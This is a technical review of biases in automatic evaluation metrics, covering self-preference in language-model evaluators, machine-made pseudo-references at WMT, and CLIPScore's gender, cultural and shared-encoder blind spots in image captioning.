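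None of this shows that a system benefits merely from resembling the metric, without any selection by it. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) tested for such a benefit in summarisation in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*. Each of their 20 evaluators scored summaries by how probable they were under a language model such as BART, T5 or GPT-2, and the same models wrote the summaries. Evaluators tended to give high scores to summaries from their own model. The effect was stronger when the evaluator and the writer had the same size and fine-tuning, and when the evaluator used no references.

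Length may explain part of this, since BART wrote some of the longest summaries and most BART-based evaluators gave longer summaries higher scores. Liu and colleagues also used 100 articles for which experts had rated BART's and T5's summaries almost equally, at 4.57 and 4.52 out of 5. T5's summaries did better with T5-based evaluators and BART's with BART-based ones. This is consistent with a preference bias, but Liu and colleagues consider the sample too small for a firm conclusion.

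The 2026 round of WMT had no human references for ten of its language pairs, so Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, built pseudo-references from machine translations. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, and reference-free metrics helped to choose one translation of each. Where human references also existed, the team used each kind to rank 30 systems by chrF, which measures how many character sequences a translation shares with the reference. Agreement with the human ranking (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect) was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human references.

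Scoring systems by their resemblance to selected machine output did no visible harm to the overall ranking, but it seemed to help GPT-5.5 a lot. GPT-5.5 had written 23% of the pseudo-references, and it came first on chrF across all the language pairs but only eighth with human judges. This is consistent with the argument, since GPT-5.5 was very close to the metric's ideal. The agreement for the other systems suggests that a looser resemblance matters much less.

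All three of the project's metrics also failed to detect the same error. In an early version, the selected translation was in the wrong language for about 150 documents, often fluent Russian in place of Kazakh. It took a separate language check to fix this.

A metric can misjudge particular systems for reasons other than resemblance to itself. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) asked whether the same metric score corresponds to the same human rating for different systems. They used XCOMET, the metric that agreed best with human ratings at WMT 2023. In Chinese-to-English translation, an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst, where zero means no errors. As a result, XCOMET ranked the worst of the 15 systems 12th. Any noisy metric would show some of this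 effect, because random errors make strong and weak systems look more alike than they are, so such a deviation isn't by itself evidence of favoritism.

### References have a bias too

Deutsch and colleagues recommend collecting human references instead of relying on reference-free metrics, because comparison with references at least pushes systems toward human text. But human text is no longer always the best available. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines human translations that WMT's annotators judged alongside machine translations. A human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. The annotators found errors in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. Kovacs and colleagues collected ratings in which Gemini's ordinary output beat the human references in all six language pairs. A metric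 that scores a human translation below a machine's may now be right, so such a score is weaker evidence of bias than it was in 2019, when the systems were worse.

The available evidence on captioning is older and favors the human writers. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021), Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues rated captions for 500 COCO images without knowing who or what had written them. Their ratings, out of 5, combined accuracy with coverage of the important content.

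| Source of the captions | Human rating | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.56 | 111.5 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large | 4.25 | 141.8 | 0.784 |
| VinVL-base | 4.21 | 138.4 | 0.779 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.06 | 128.5 | 0.771 |
| Up-Down | 3.88 | 110.7 | 0.746 |

The raters ranked the human captions clearly first, but CIDEr scored them level with Up-Down, the weakest captioner. A photo of a fire hydrant whose spray makes a rainbow shows why. A machine caption that mentioned only the hydrant, the water and the street scored 205.2, while a human caption that also mentioned the rainbow scored 120.5. The better caption lost points for differing from the references, the same fault that Deutsch and colleagues find in reference-free metrics. Captioners trained on COCO learn to write what most of its annotators would write, and CIDEr gives such captions high scores.

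### Whether the argument holds for CLIPScore

CLIPScore ranked all five sources in that table in the same order as human raters did, so it did not place machine captions above better human ones. It may still have scored the human captions too low. In the human ratings, the human captions lead VinVL-large by 0.31, nearly as much as VinVL-large leads Up-Down (0.37). In CLIPScore, those leads are 0.007 and 0.038. Kasai and colleagues found that the human captions were better mainly because they covered more of the important content, and CLIPScore may be only weakly sensitive to such details.

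The uncontroversial parts of the argument apply to CLIPScore. A search procedure could use it to generate text. Each image must also have a highest-scoring text, because CLIP's 77-token limit means it can distinguish only a finite number of texts.

The first problem with applying this argument to CLIPScore is the claim that systems score higher the more their output resembles the metric's highest-scoring text. Prism-src contains a model that learned to translate, so its highest-scoring text is usually a plausible translation, and other translation models may well write something similar. But OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with texts, not to write, so the text with the highest CLIPScore could be a jumble of repeated keywords that no ordinary captioner would produce. If every captioner's output is far from that text, there is no obvious reason for a CLIP-based captioner's output to be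 closer than the rest.

Nor does a high CLIPScore require captions to resemble each other. If two captions both have a cosine of s with the image, the angle between them can be up to twice the angle between each caption and the image. Their cosine with each other can therefore be as low as

$$2s^2 - 1$$

If two captions each have a typical cosine of 0.3 with the image, the cosine between them can be as low as −0.82, so their embeddings could point in nearly opposite directions and still get the same score. Real captions of the same photo are much closer together than that, but not because their scores are equal.

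The similarity between a model and the metric is also of a different kind in captioning. A translation system and Prism-src's model both translate, and may have learned to do so from similar texts. A captioner with a CLIP encoder shares only the image encoder with CLIPScore, and its wording comes from a separate language model. The captioner and CLIPScore may share a blind spot, but the argument is no reason to expect one. It concerns similar outputs, and two captioners with different encoders can write the same sentence.

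The risk from optimization carries over to CLIPScore. A developer can run CLIPScore on candidate captions for the test images and output the highest-scoring one, which isn't possible with CIDEr because the references are hidden. The translation results suggest that captions chosen this way could score higher without being better. But a captioner that merely contains CLIP's image encoder hasn't been optimized for a high score. Showing that CLIPScore overrates it requires separate evidence, such as a specific mistake that the captioner makes and CLIPScore doesn't penalize.

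## Gender stereotypes shared by CLIPScore and a captioning model

Captioning models sometimes get a person's gender wrong. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIPScore penalizes this mistake in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*. They used FIBER, a captioning model that contains no part of CLIP, and found that CLIPScore mostly failed to distinguish FIBER's wrong captions from corrected ones.

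### The gender-swap test

Qiu and colleagues' dataset, PAO-EvalBias, has 92,049 images of people. Each image illustrates one of 88 professions, 52 activities or 39 objects. They searched the web for phrases such as "a woman who is a dentist", added images from COCO and an earlier bias dataset, and had annotators remove images that didn't fit the phrase. Every image has a correct caption and a wrong one that differs only in gender, such as "a man who is a dentist". The gender labels cover only men and women and depend on how the person looks.

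For each concept, the researchers calculated how often a metric gave the correct caption the higher score, separately for images of men and images of women:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy on images of women} - \text{accuracy on images of men}$$

They called a concept biased if this gap was statistically significant (p < 0.05). They tested this with bootstrap resampling, which recalculates a result on many random samples of the same images.

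Under CLIPScore, 54.9% of concepts were biased, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For one photo of a male nurse, CLIPScore scored the wrong caption, "a woman who is a nurse", higher than "a man who is a nurse" (0.712 to 0.670). It also scored the wrong caption higher for a female chef (0.629 to 0.611).

The 54.9% is a share of concepts, so it doesn't measure how large the gaps are. Most concepts have around 200 images of each gender. With that many images, a gap of about six percentage points is enough to be statistically significant if accuracy is near 90%.

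Only some of the gaps match gender stereotypes. CLIPScore leaned toward "woman" for makeup artists, secretaries and necklaces, and toward "man" for miners, plumbers and basketball. But it also leaned toward "woman" for soldiers, judges, guns and cigars, and toward "man" for perfume. About two-thirds of the biased concepts that Qiu and colleagues list lean toward "woman", so part of the result may be a general tilt toward that word.

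Some gaps could also come from other people in the picture. A male makeup artist often appears with a female client, and a metric that treats captions as a bag of words may match "woman" to the client.

Qiu and colleagues repeated the analysis without 15 concepts that had very uneven numbers of men and women, and the share of biased concepts fell to 50.9%. But the published percentages for activities and objects can be reproduced only if the totals still include the removed concepts (28 of 52 and 19 of 39). Without them, the shares would be 58% and 50%, so at least part of the drop comes from how the percentages were calculated.

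### FIBER and its corrected copy

A metric's bias matters more if captioners make the mistakes it fails to penalize. FIBER got the gender wrong in 6.3% of its captions for PAO-EvalBias. FIBER's error rates for men and women differed significantly on 58.6% of the concepts.

To test whether CLIPScore penalizes FIBER's gender errors, Qiu and colleagues made a corrected copy of the model's captions. If a caption used "man" for a woman and contained no female words, they changed "man" to "woman", and they did the reverse for images of men. They left out captions that this rule couldn't fix. Then they compared the CLIPScores of the original and corrected captions.

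| | Professions | Activities | Objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts biased under CLIPScore | 51.8% | 61.5% | 51.3% | 54.9% |
| Concepts biased in FIBER's captions | 60.0% | 57.7% | 56.4% | 58.6% |
| Average CLIPScore, original captions | 0.653 | 0.674 | 0.654 | 0.662 |
| Average CLIPScore, corrected captions | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.662 |
| Original caption scored higher | 54.8% | 55.9% | 39.7% | 53.7% |

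Overall, correcting the gender did not change the average score. CLIPScore scored the wrong caption higher in 53.7% of cases, compared with about 50% if it had ignored gender.

For objects, by contrast, CLIPScore scored the corrected caption higher 60.3% of the time, and the average score rose by 0.024. The object category barely affected the overall result because it seems to make up only about a tenth of the corrected captions, judging from how the three categories combine into 53.7%. CLIPScore was biased on about as many object concepts as professions, so the share of biased concepts poorly predicts whether it will detect a captioner's actual errors.

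Qiu and colleagues conclude that CLIPScore cannot distinguish biased captions from debiased ones. The overall figures fit that conclusion, but there are two possible explanations. CLIP and FIBER may have learned the same stereotypes, in which case FIBER's errors fall where CLIPScore is weakest. Or FIBER's errors may come mostly from images where the person's gender is hard to see, such as when the figure is small or facing away. Even a metric with no stereotypes would do badly on those images.

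Hard images alone should produce a result near 50%, and 53.7% is only slightly worse. The figures for professions and activities are a little further from 50%, which slightly favors a shared stereotype as the explanation. A better test would have people judge the same images, or would check whether CLIPScore does worse on FIBER's errors than on equally difficult images that FIBER got right.

The undeserved benefit to FIBER is also small. If CLIPScore had penalized every gender error by 0.024, as it did on average for objects, FIBER's average score would be about 0.0015 lower, since the errors affect 6.3% of captions. That could still matter when captioners' averages are only thousandths apart.

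Correcting the COCO captions lowered CLIPScore from 0.763 to 0.762 but raised CIDEr from 132.2 to 147.0. This comparison involves at most about 70 captions, because FIBER got the gender wrong in only 1.4% of its captions for the 5,000 test images.

### A shared bias without shared weights

*Coarse-to-Fine Vision-Language Pre-training with Fusion in the Backbone* (Dou, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) describes FIBER, a model with no weights from CLIP. Its image encoder is a Swin Transformer that started from weights trained on ImageNet, and its text encoder started from RoBERTa, a language model. Dou and colleagues connected the two with extra layers that let each encoder use information from the other, then trained the combined model on about 4 million captioned images.

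FIBER was trained partly like CLIP. One of its three training tasks was to match images with texts in a batch, using a loss like CLIP's. Its training data included Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with their alt text, and CLIP also learned from web images and text. ImageNet may be another source of stereotypes, since *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes earlier research in which models trained on ImageNet learned human-like gender and racial biases.

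If the two models share a stereotype, it must therefore come from similar data or similar training, and tests that only swap encoders could miss it. Suppose a researcher compares captioners that use CLIP's image encoder with captioners that don't, to see whether CLIPScore favors the first group. FIBER would belong to the second group, as an unrelated control. But if CLIPScore overlooks the same gender errors in both groups, both groups' scores will be too high by the same amount, and the test will find no bias because the excess cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's scores from the other's.

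Replacing CLIP with a different evaluator might not help if the new one also learned from web text. The gender-swap test doesn't need a captioner or an evaluator that is free of the stereotype, because people have checked the gender in each image.

### Training FIBER on CLIPScore

Qiu and colleagues then used CLIPScore as the reward for training FIBER, which generated five captions at each step.

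On PAO-EvalBias, this raised FIBER's average CLIPScore from 0.697 to 0.727, but gender errors also rose, from 6.3% to 6.8%. The 95% confidence intervals for the two error rates (6.07% to 6.52% and 6.58% to 7.03%) don't overlap. The share of biased concepts rose from 58.6% to 61.3%.

This is evidence that optimizing for a biased metric can strengthen the same bias in a captioner. But the increase is only half a percentage point, and the intervals only account for the choice of test images, so a second training run might have given a different result. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from CLIPScore in particular, because Qiu and colleagues report no PAO-EvalBias results with a different reward.

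They do report other rewards on COCO, where human captions are available:

| Reward | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Gender errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 0.754 | 128.6 | 1.4% |
| CLIPScore | 0.776 | 130.9 | 1.6% |
| CIDEr | 0.753 | 142.2 | 1.2% |
| CLIPScore + CIDEr | 0.766 | 143.4 | 1.3% |

The differences are too small to rely on, although the results fall in the order one would expect if CLIPScore spreads gender bias and CIDEr reduces it. The increase from 1.4% to 1.6% is at most ten captions, and the confidence intervals (0.92% to 1.88% and 1.12% to 2.08%) largely overlap. The paper's text describes this increase as significant, but its results table does not mark it as such.

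CIDEr also rose slightly when CLIPScore was the reward, so the captions did not get worse in general. A developer checking only the usual metrics would have seen most improve and none get worse.

### Adding CIDEr to CLIPScore

As a remedy, Qiu and colleagues propose adding CIDEr to CLIPScore:

$$\text{hybrid score} = \text{CLIPScore} + \text{CIDEr}$$

On PAO-EvalBias, the hybrid metric was not biased on any of the concepts. Neither was CIDEr alone, nor were BLEU, SPICE and the other two word-overlap metrics tested.

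The references guarantee this result for word-overlap metrics because they state the correct gender. The reference for a female dentist is "a photo of a woman who is a dentist". The correct caption, "a woman who is a dentist", repeats all but the first three words, while the wrong caption has "man" instead of "woman". The correct caption therefore always scores higher, for both men and women, so the gap between them is zero. This shows that a metric can check gender when the reference states it, but it isn't evidence that the metric is fair in other respects.

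CIDEr determines which caption the hybrid metric prefers because its range is much larger than CLIPScore's. For the male nurse, the correct caption scored 7.00 on CIDEr and the wrong one scored 3.00. CLIPScore favored the wrong caption by 0.04, about a hundredth of CIDEr's margin, which was too little to change the outcome.

On real data, the remedy works only if the references state the right gender. If the human annotators wrote "a person riding a bike", CIDEr can't show whether "man" or "woman" is correct. The hybrid also can't be calculated for an image with no references, so it loses CLIPScore's main advantage. It also brings back CIDEr's bias toward captions that resemble the references.

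The hybrid of CLIPScore and CIDEr agreed with people slightly better than either metric alone. On Flickr8K-Expert, its Kendall's tau was 53.8, compared with 51.5 for CLIPScore and 43.9 for CIDEr. Adding SPICE instead of CIDEr gave 55.1. But this advantage may depend on using a weak CLIP model. Gomes and colleagues' multilingual study tested the hybrid on four sets of human ratings. With the small CLIP model that CLIPScore normally uses, adding CIDEr raised agreement on three of the four. With Apple's larger model, it lowered agreement on three of the four, for example from 55.9 to 54.7 on Composite. RefCLIPScore, which also uses reference captions, did better than the hybrid on all four with the larger model.

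### Later evidence on gender

In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) studied CLIPScore as a metric for image generators, where it measures how well an image fits its prompt. They collected photos of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and scored each photo against the prompts "doctor" and "nurse".

| Prompt | Images of men | Images of women |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.800 | 0.780 |
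| nurse | 0.772 | 0.833 |

Both prompts used the same images. If the photos of men had been better, men would have scored higher on both, so the reversal between the two rows is good evidence of a stereotype. This comparison avoids the ambiguity of the gender-swap test, in which a general bias toward the word "woman" could produce many of the gaps. Its main weakness is that it covers only two occupations.

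Kuchlous and colleagues say that a generator producing only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5% higher than a balanced one. According to their figures, however, it would score about 2.5% higher than a balanced generator and over 5% higher than one producing only female doctors and only male nurses.

CLIP's text embeddings also associate occupations with genders. Of 12 occupations tested, "nurse", "receptionist" and "hairdresser" had embeddings closer to their female versions (such as "female nurse") than to their male versions. The other nine, including "firefighter" and "teacher", were closer to their male versions. Part of the bias is therefore in CLIP's text encoder, and changing only the image encoder might not remove it.

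Their remedy needs no references. To score an image for "doctor", they compare it with both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keep the higher score. This kept scores roughly constant as the proportion of men changed. The method makes sense for a prompt that doesn't mention gender, but it would not work for captions that do, because "a man who is a dentist" and "a woman who is a dentist" would always get the same score and the metric could not detect gender errors.

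*DebFilter* (2026) reports that generated images of men tended to score higher with gender-neutral prompts, while images its method had changed to show women scored higher with prompts such as "a female sheriff". This suggests that CLIP treats men as the default for many occupations.

Retrieval results are harder to interpret. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes an earlier experiment in which about 6.4 of the top 10 COCO images that CLIP found for gender-neutral searches showed men. COCO has many more pictures of men than of women, so a search that ignored gender might have produced a similar number.

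In the most recent study of captions, *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six multimodal models a few captioned example images before asking for a new caption. The examples showed only men in some runs and only women in others. With eight examples of men, five of the six models shifted toward more errors on images of women in COCO. With examples of women, all six shifted the other way on a dataset with longer descriptions. CLIPScore stayed nearly constant throughout.

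This supports the finding that average CLIPScores don't reveal gender bias, and it does so with newer models. But it isn't evidence that CLIP shares the models' stereotypes, because BLEU, which compares captions with human references, also stayed stable. Before the models were given any examples, their captioning error rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points, and the shifts were smaller than in the study's other gender task. When so few captions change, and each by only a word or two, the average of almost any metric will barely change.

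These later studies support the claim that CLIP's scores contain gender stereotypes, but none of them repeated the comparison between FIBER and its corrected copy, or the training run with CLIPScore as the reward. The evidence that a captioner's errors coincide with CLIPScore's still comes from one captioner.

### Culture and geography

Most research on cultural bias in CLIPScore is also about generated images. In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) asked people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia to annotate images of six everyday objects, such as cars and cooking pots, and collected over 65,000 annotations. CLIPScore was a good measure of whether the object was present, and it worked equally well for annotators in all three regions.

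CLIPScore was much less reliable at judging whether an image looked like a particular region. Generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia, which often had stereotyped features such as rudimentary buildings, scored 2 to 5 points higher for their region than generated images of Europe or real photos did. The gap between regions suggests that CLIPScore rewards stereotypes, since the generators were told which region to show for Europe as well. Real photos are not a fair comparison because they were not made to match a prompt. Annotators from outside a region also tended to find stereotyped images more representative than local people did, so human ratings can have the same bias if the raters all come from elsewhere.

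Three other studies found that CLIPScore or similar metrics agree poorly with people on cultural matters:

- *CulturalFrames* (2025) collected 10,911 annotations in ten countries and found that existing metrics for image generators correlated poorly with human judgments of how well images met cultural expectations.
- *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) had image models edit pictures repeatedly. After five rounds, human quality ratings had fallen by 44% on average, but CLIPScore had risen slightly.
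- *CultureScore* (2026) compared CLIPScore's ratings of video frames with those of 45 people from nine countries. The correlation was −0.22, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Low agreement with people can come from noise as well as bias. A metric is biased if its errors consistently favor one group or one kind of image, as they appeared to in Hall and colleagues' study.

Yun and Kim's (2024) captioning system, CIC, uses BLIP-2 to answer questions about cultural details in an image, such as clothing and architecture, and ChatGPT to add the answers to the caption. In a small study, 45 people from four cultural groups chose which of four captions best described the cultural content of images from their own culture. All four groups chose CIC's captions most often. CLIPScore also ranked CIC first for Western, South Asian and East Asian images, but for African images it gave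 CIC 0.681 and GIT, an ordinary captioner, 0.697. African participants chose CIC's captions 44% of the time and GIT's 17%.

That is one disagreement out of four, from a survey with roughly a dozen people per group. The participants were also judging cultural description specifically, and a caption can do well on that while being less accurate overall.

Gomes and colleagues tested multilingual versions of CLIPScore on images and captions in five languages. The metric had to score images that fit a caption higher than images that didn't. In the harder version of the test, their multilingual CLIP model was right 87.0% of the time for Turkish but only 65.3% for Swahili. When they translated the captions and used an English-only model, Swahili was still the lowest of the five, at 70.1%. The language of the captions therefore probably doesn't fully explain the low Swahili score, although poor translations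 or harder images could also contribute. Each caption described a pair of images, but CLIPScore can rate only one at a time, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary captions.

None of these studies measured racial bias in caption scores. In 2023, Qiu and colleagues listed race as a subject for future work.

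## Captioning models that use CLIP's own image encoder

Unlike FIBER, many captioners contain CLIP's own image encoder. Their developers did not train them to raise CLIPScore, but their language models get information about the picture only through that encoder, and CLIPScore is computed with an encoder from the same family.

There is good evidence that CLIP's image encoder loses some visible details and that CLIPScore often fails to penalize captions that get details wrong. But no one seems to have directly tested whether CLIPScore overrates captioners that use a CLIP encoder compared with equally good captioners that don't.

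### From the picture to the caption

The simplest example is the captioner that Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021), in *ClipCap*, built from CLIP and GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into one embedding, the same kind of vector that CLIPScore compares with the caption.
2. A small mapping network converts this embedding into ten vectors, each the size of one of GPT-2's word embeddings.
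3. GPT-2 treats the ten vectors as the beginning of a text and continues it, one token at a time.

Training makes the human captions in the training set more probable. It changes the mapping network and, in one version, GPT-2 as well, but not CLIP. It uses no metric, since Mokady and colleagues deliberately skipped the extra stage in which many developers train a captioner to raise its CIDEr score. The lighter version needs only six hours of training on COCO with one GTX 1080 graphics card, which helps explain why this design became popular.

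LLaVA, a multimodal language model from 2023, has a similar structure. An adapter converts the output of CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder into input for the language model Vicuna. However, LLaVA passes on much more of that output. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) tested versions in which the language model received 256 or 576 vectors per image, one for each patch. CLIPScore uses only one overall embedding of the image, so a detail missing from that embedding can still reach LLaVA.

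Neither captioner uses CLIP's text encoder, which processes the caption during scoring. *MultiCapCLIP*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), does use it, and learns to write captions without any images. In training, the text encoder embeds a caption and a language model learns to reconstruct the caption from the embedding. At test time, an image embedding replaces the text embedding. The system also finds which of 1,000 common noun phrases have the highest cosine similarity with the image and gives those to the language model as hints. CLIPScore uses almost the same calculation, so the hints push the caption toward phrases that CLIP already matches with the image.

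| | Taken from CLIP's image encoder | CLIP's text encoder | What writes the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | One embedding | Used to read the caption | – |
| ClipCap | One embedding | Not used | GPT-2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 patch vectors | Not used | Vicuna |
| MultiCapCLIP | One embedding, plus the closest noun phrases | Used in training and for the hints | A language model trained from scratch |

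Yang and colleagues evaluated MultiCapCLIP with word-overlap metrics and SPICE, and Mokady and colleagues did the same for ClipCap, so neither paper shows how its captioner scores on CLIPScore.

### The claim that CLIP scores its relatives highly

In the paper that introduced L-CLIPScore, Li and colleagues write that no embedding-based metric can be used on a captioner trained with the same embeddings. When CLIP does the scoring, they write, it will "naturally return a high score" to a captioner trained with CLIP's embeddings.

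They report no experiment testing this claim. The captioners they trained used bottom-up and VinVL image features, neither of which comes from CLIP, so the claim applies to no captioner in the paper. The claim also refers to captioners trained with both CLIP's vision and language embeddings, which describes MultiCapCLIP better than ClipCap or LLaVA.

ClipCap trains GPT-2 to imitate human captions, with CLIP's embedding as the source of information about the picture. This training doesn't reward a high cosine similarity between the caption and the image, so sharing CLIP's encoder doesn't automatically give ClipCap an undeserved advantage. It gains one only if the encoder loses information about the image and the score doesn't penalize the resulting mistake.

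### A shared blind spot, step by step

Suppose two photos show the same dog on the same lawn, facing left in the first and right in the second, and the cosine between their CLIP embeddings is 0.98. ClipCap's mapping network gets almost the same input for both, so GPT-2 will probably write the same caption for both. If that caption is "a dog facing left on the grass", it is wrong for the second photo.

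CLIPScore compares the wrong caption with almost the same image vector as before, so the score barely changes. But would the correct caption have scored higher? There is a limit to how much higher. Let *a* be the cosine between the two photos and *b* the cosine between the two captions, one with "left" and one with "right". For each photo, take the cosine of its correct caption minus the cosine of the wrong one. The sum of these two margins can't exceed

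$$2\sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}$$

If *a* and *b* are both 0.98, the limit is 0.04. That is an average of 0.02 per photo, or 0.05 after CLIPScore multiplies by 2.5. The margins reach this limit only if the difference between the photos points in exactly the same direction as the difference between the captions, and there's no reason to expect that in a space with hundreds of dimensions. One margin can also be negative, because the caption with "left" may have a slightly higher cosine with both photos. CLIPScore then gives the wrong caption a higher score for the photo where "left" is incorrect.

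A captioner that doesn't use CLIP might make just as many mistakes but sometimes call the dog a goat. CLIPScore usually drops a lot when a caption names the wrong animal. People might consider the two captioners equally accurate, but the CLIP-based one would get a higher CLIPScore.

As with gender errors, the excess cancels out if both captioners confuse left and right equally often.

ClipCap may provide a real example. It failed to mention a bicycle next to a train, and Mokady and colleagues say that this error was "inherited from the CLIP model", which had not picked up the bicycle. If they are right, CLIPScore would have given a caption little or no credit for mentioning the bicycle. However, they don't report testing this explanation, and a captioner can also leave out a bicycle because many human captions omit such details.

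### What CLIP's image encoder loses

To find real pairs like the two dog photos, Tong and colleagues searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between their CLIP embeddings but below 0.6 between their DINOv2 embeddings. DINOv2 is an image encoder trained without any text. The researchers then looked at the pairs and wrote questions about the visible differences, such as which way a dog is facing.

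The resulting test has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7% of the pairs right, and the original LLaVA only about 6%. A model that can't tell the two images apart would be expected to score far below chance, because giving both images the same answer never earns credit for the pair.

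They also tested CLIP models directly, checking whether the models matched short descriptions to the right images, which is close to what CLIPScore does. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of three models matched correctly. SigLIP is a newer encoder from Google that learns from image-text pairs with a different loss, and DFN is a CLIP-style model trained on more carefully filtered data.

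| Kind of difference | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP | DFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Presence of a specific feature | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| State and condition | 20.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Quantity | 20.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Position and relations | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Color and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Physical structure | 20.0 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
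| Text in the image | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Viewpoint | 13.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Average | 19.3 | 37.8 | 39.3 |

The newer encoders do about twice as well on average, but their lead is probably exaggerated. Tong and colleagues used OpenAI's ViT-L/14 to find the pairs, so most of the test consists of images that this model confuses. SigLIP might do just as badly on pairs that it embeds almost identically. Each kind of difference has only 15 pairs, so each pair counts for 6.7 percentage points. Still, none of the ten models tested got more than 27% on orientation, on text or on the presence of a specific feature. The comparison includes no encoders released since January 2024.

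Across the nine kinds of difference, the correlation with CLIP's accuracy was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use a CLIP encoder. But it was also 0.79 for Google's Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, neither of which is known to contain CLIP. Tong and colleagues suggest that CLIP's limitations affect these closed models too. A simpler explanation is that some kinds of difference are hard for most models, whatever encoder they use. Nine data points are too few to determine which explanation is right.

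The same researchers found stronger evidence by changing the encoder. When they replaced 75% of the original LLaVA's CLIP features with features from DINOv2, its score on the pairs rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, so the CLIP encoder was responsible for some of LLaVA's mistakes. The change also lowered LLaVA's score on a test of following instructions from 81.8 to 75.8.

However, LLaVA-1.5 also did much better than LLaVA while still using only CLIP. At the same image resolution, LLaVA answered 6.0% of the pairs correctly, and LLaVA-1.5, which had different training data and a newer language model, answered 24.7% correctly. CLIP's patch vectors therefore probably contain more of the missing detail than the first LLaVA used, so a wrong answer from a CLIP-based model doesn't prove that the information was absent from CLIP.

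These results all concern answers to questions. A captioning model can omit details, and most captions of a dog leave out which way it is facing. Captions may therefore contain far fewer of these mistakes than answers on a test designed to provoke them.

### What CLIPScore fails to penalize

A metric shares a captioning model's blind spot only if it also misses the model's mistakes. Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested CLIPScore, PAC-S and UMIC on captions with small, plausible errors. UMIC is a useful comparison because it is built on a different image-text model, UNITER.

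The test captions come from a large set of questions about images, with each question and its answer converted into a sentence such as "The color of the grass is brown". The wrong captions use incorrect answers from another model, ALBEF, which makes them more realistic than captions with randomly swapped words. The table shows how often each metric failed to score the correct caption above the wrong one. Random guessing would fail 50% of the time.

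| Change to the caption | CLIPScore | PAC-S | UMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's wrong answer | 46.3% | 46.8% | 46.0% |
| Negation | 41.4% | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Shuffled words | 34.3% | 43.1% | 9.2% |

On the model's wrong answers, all three metrics were barely better than chance, whereas people chose the wrong caption in 15.4% of cases. Ahmadi and Agrawal checked 100 of the answers marked as wrong and found that ten were right, so some of the metrics' failures aren't real. But ten is far too few to explain a failure rate of 46%.

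UMIC missed plausible errors as often as the two CLIP-based metrics, which makes it harder to blame CLIP in particular. Switching to UMIC would not remove the problem, and a captioner could benefit from these missed errors without using a CLIP encoder. The CLIP-based metrics do handle shuffled words worse than UMIC. UMIC was trained to tell human captions from similar wrong ones, which may matter more than the choice of UNITER over CLIP.

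CLIPScore is also very sensitive to which objects a caption names. For one photo of a giraffe on brown grass, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736 and the correct sentence scored 0.405 (on a scale stretched to run from 0 to 1). Over 23,841 such sets, captions with an object from the image in place of the answer averaged 0.526, compared with 0.501 for the correct captions. Captions that named three objects in the image scored 0.561, while those that named one scored 0.449. Captions also scored higher when they named larger objects.

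This suggests that a CLIP-based captioner could also score higher without making any mistakes. Large objects probably dominate CLIP's embedding of the image. A captioner that works from this embedding may tend to mention those objects, and captions that mention them get higher CLIPScores. A different captioner might mention a small but important object, such as the knife beside a pizza, and get a lower score for an equally good caption. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the effect could be small because human captions mention large objects too.

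### Why the advantage may be small

ClipCap's language model, GPT-2, makes some mistakes that have nothing to do with CLIP. Mokady and colleagues trained one version of ClipCap on captions from the web, and it captioned a photo of a bedroom "The property is on the market for £ 1". GPT-2 had learned this from property advertisements in the training data. There is no particular reason to expect CLIPScore to miss such a mistake. CLIPScore is also poor at detecting shuffled words, but this does little to raise ClipCap's scores because GPT-2 rarely shuffles words.

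As with BLIP-2, the captioner and the metric often contain different versions of CLIP. LLaVA uses ViT-L/14 and MultiCapCLIP uses ViT-B/16, while CLIPScore usually uses ViT-B/32. Even closely related versions make different mistakes. Tong and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at two image resolutions and found almost the same averages, 19.3% and 20.0%. But on color and appearance, the low-resolution version matched eight of the 15 pairs correctly and the high-resolution version only three. On state and condition, the low-resolution version matched three and the high-resolution version six. These numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that one CLIP model's blind spots are also another's. The test pairs weren't chosen using ViT-B/32, so they don't show how many of LLaVA's mistakes the standard CLIPScore would miss.

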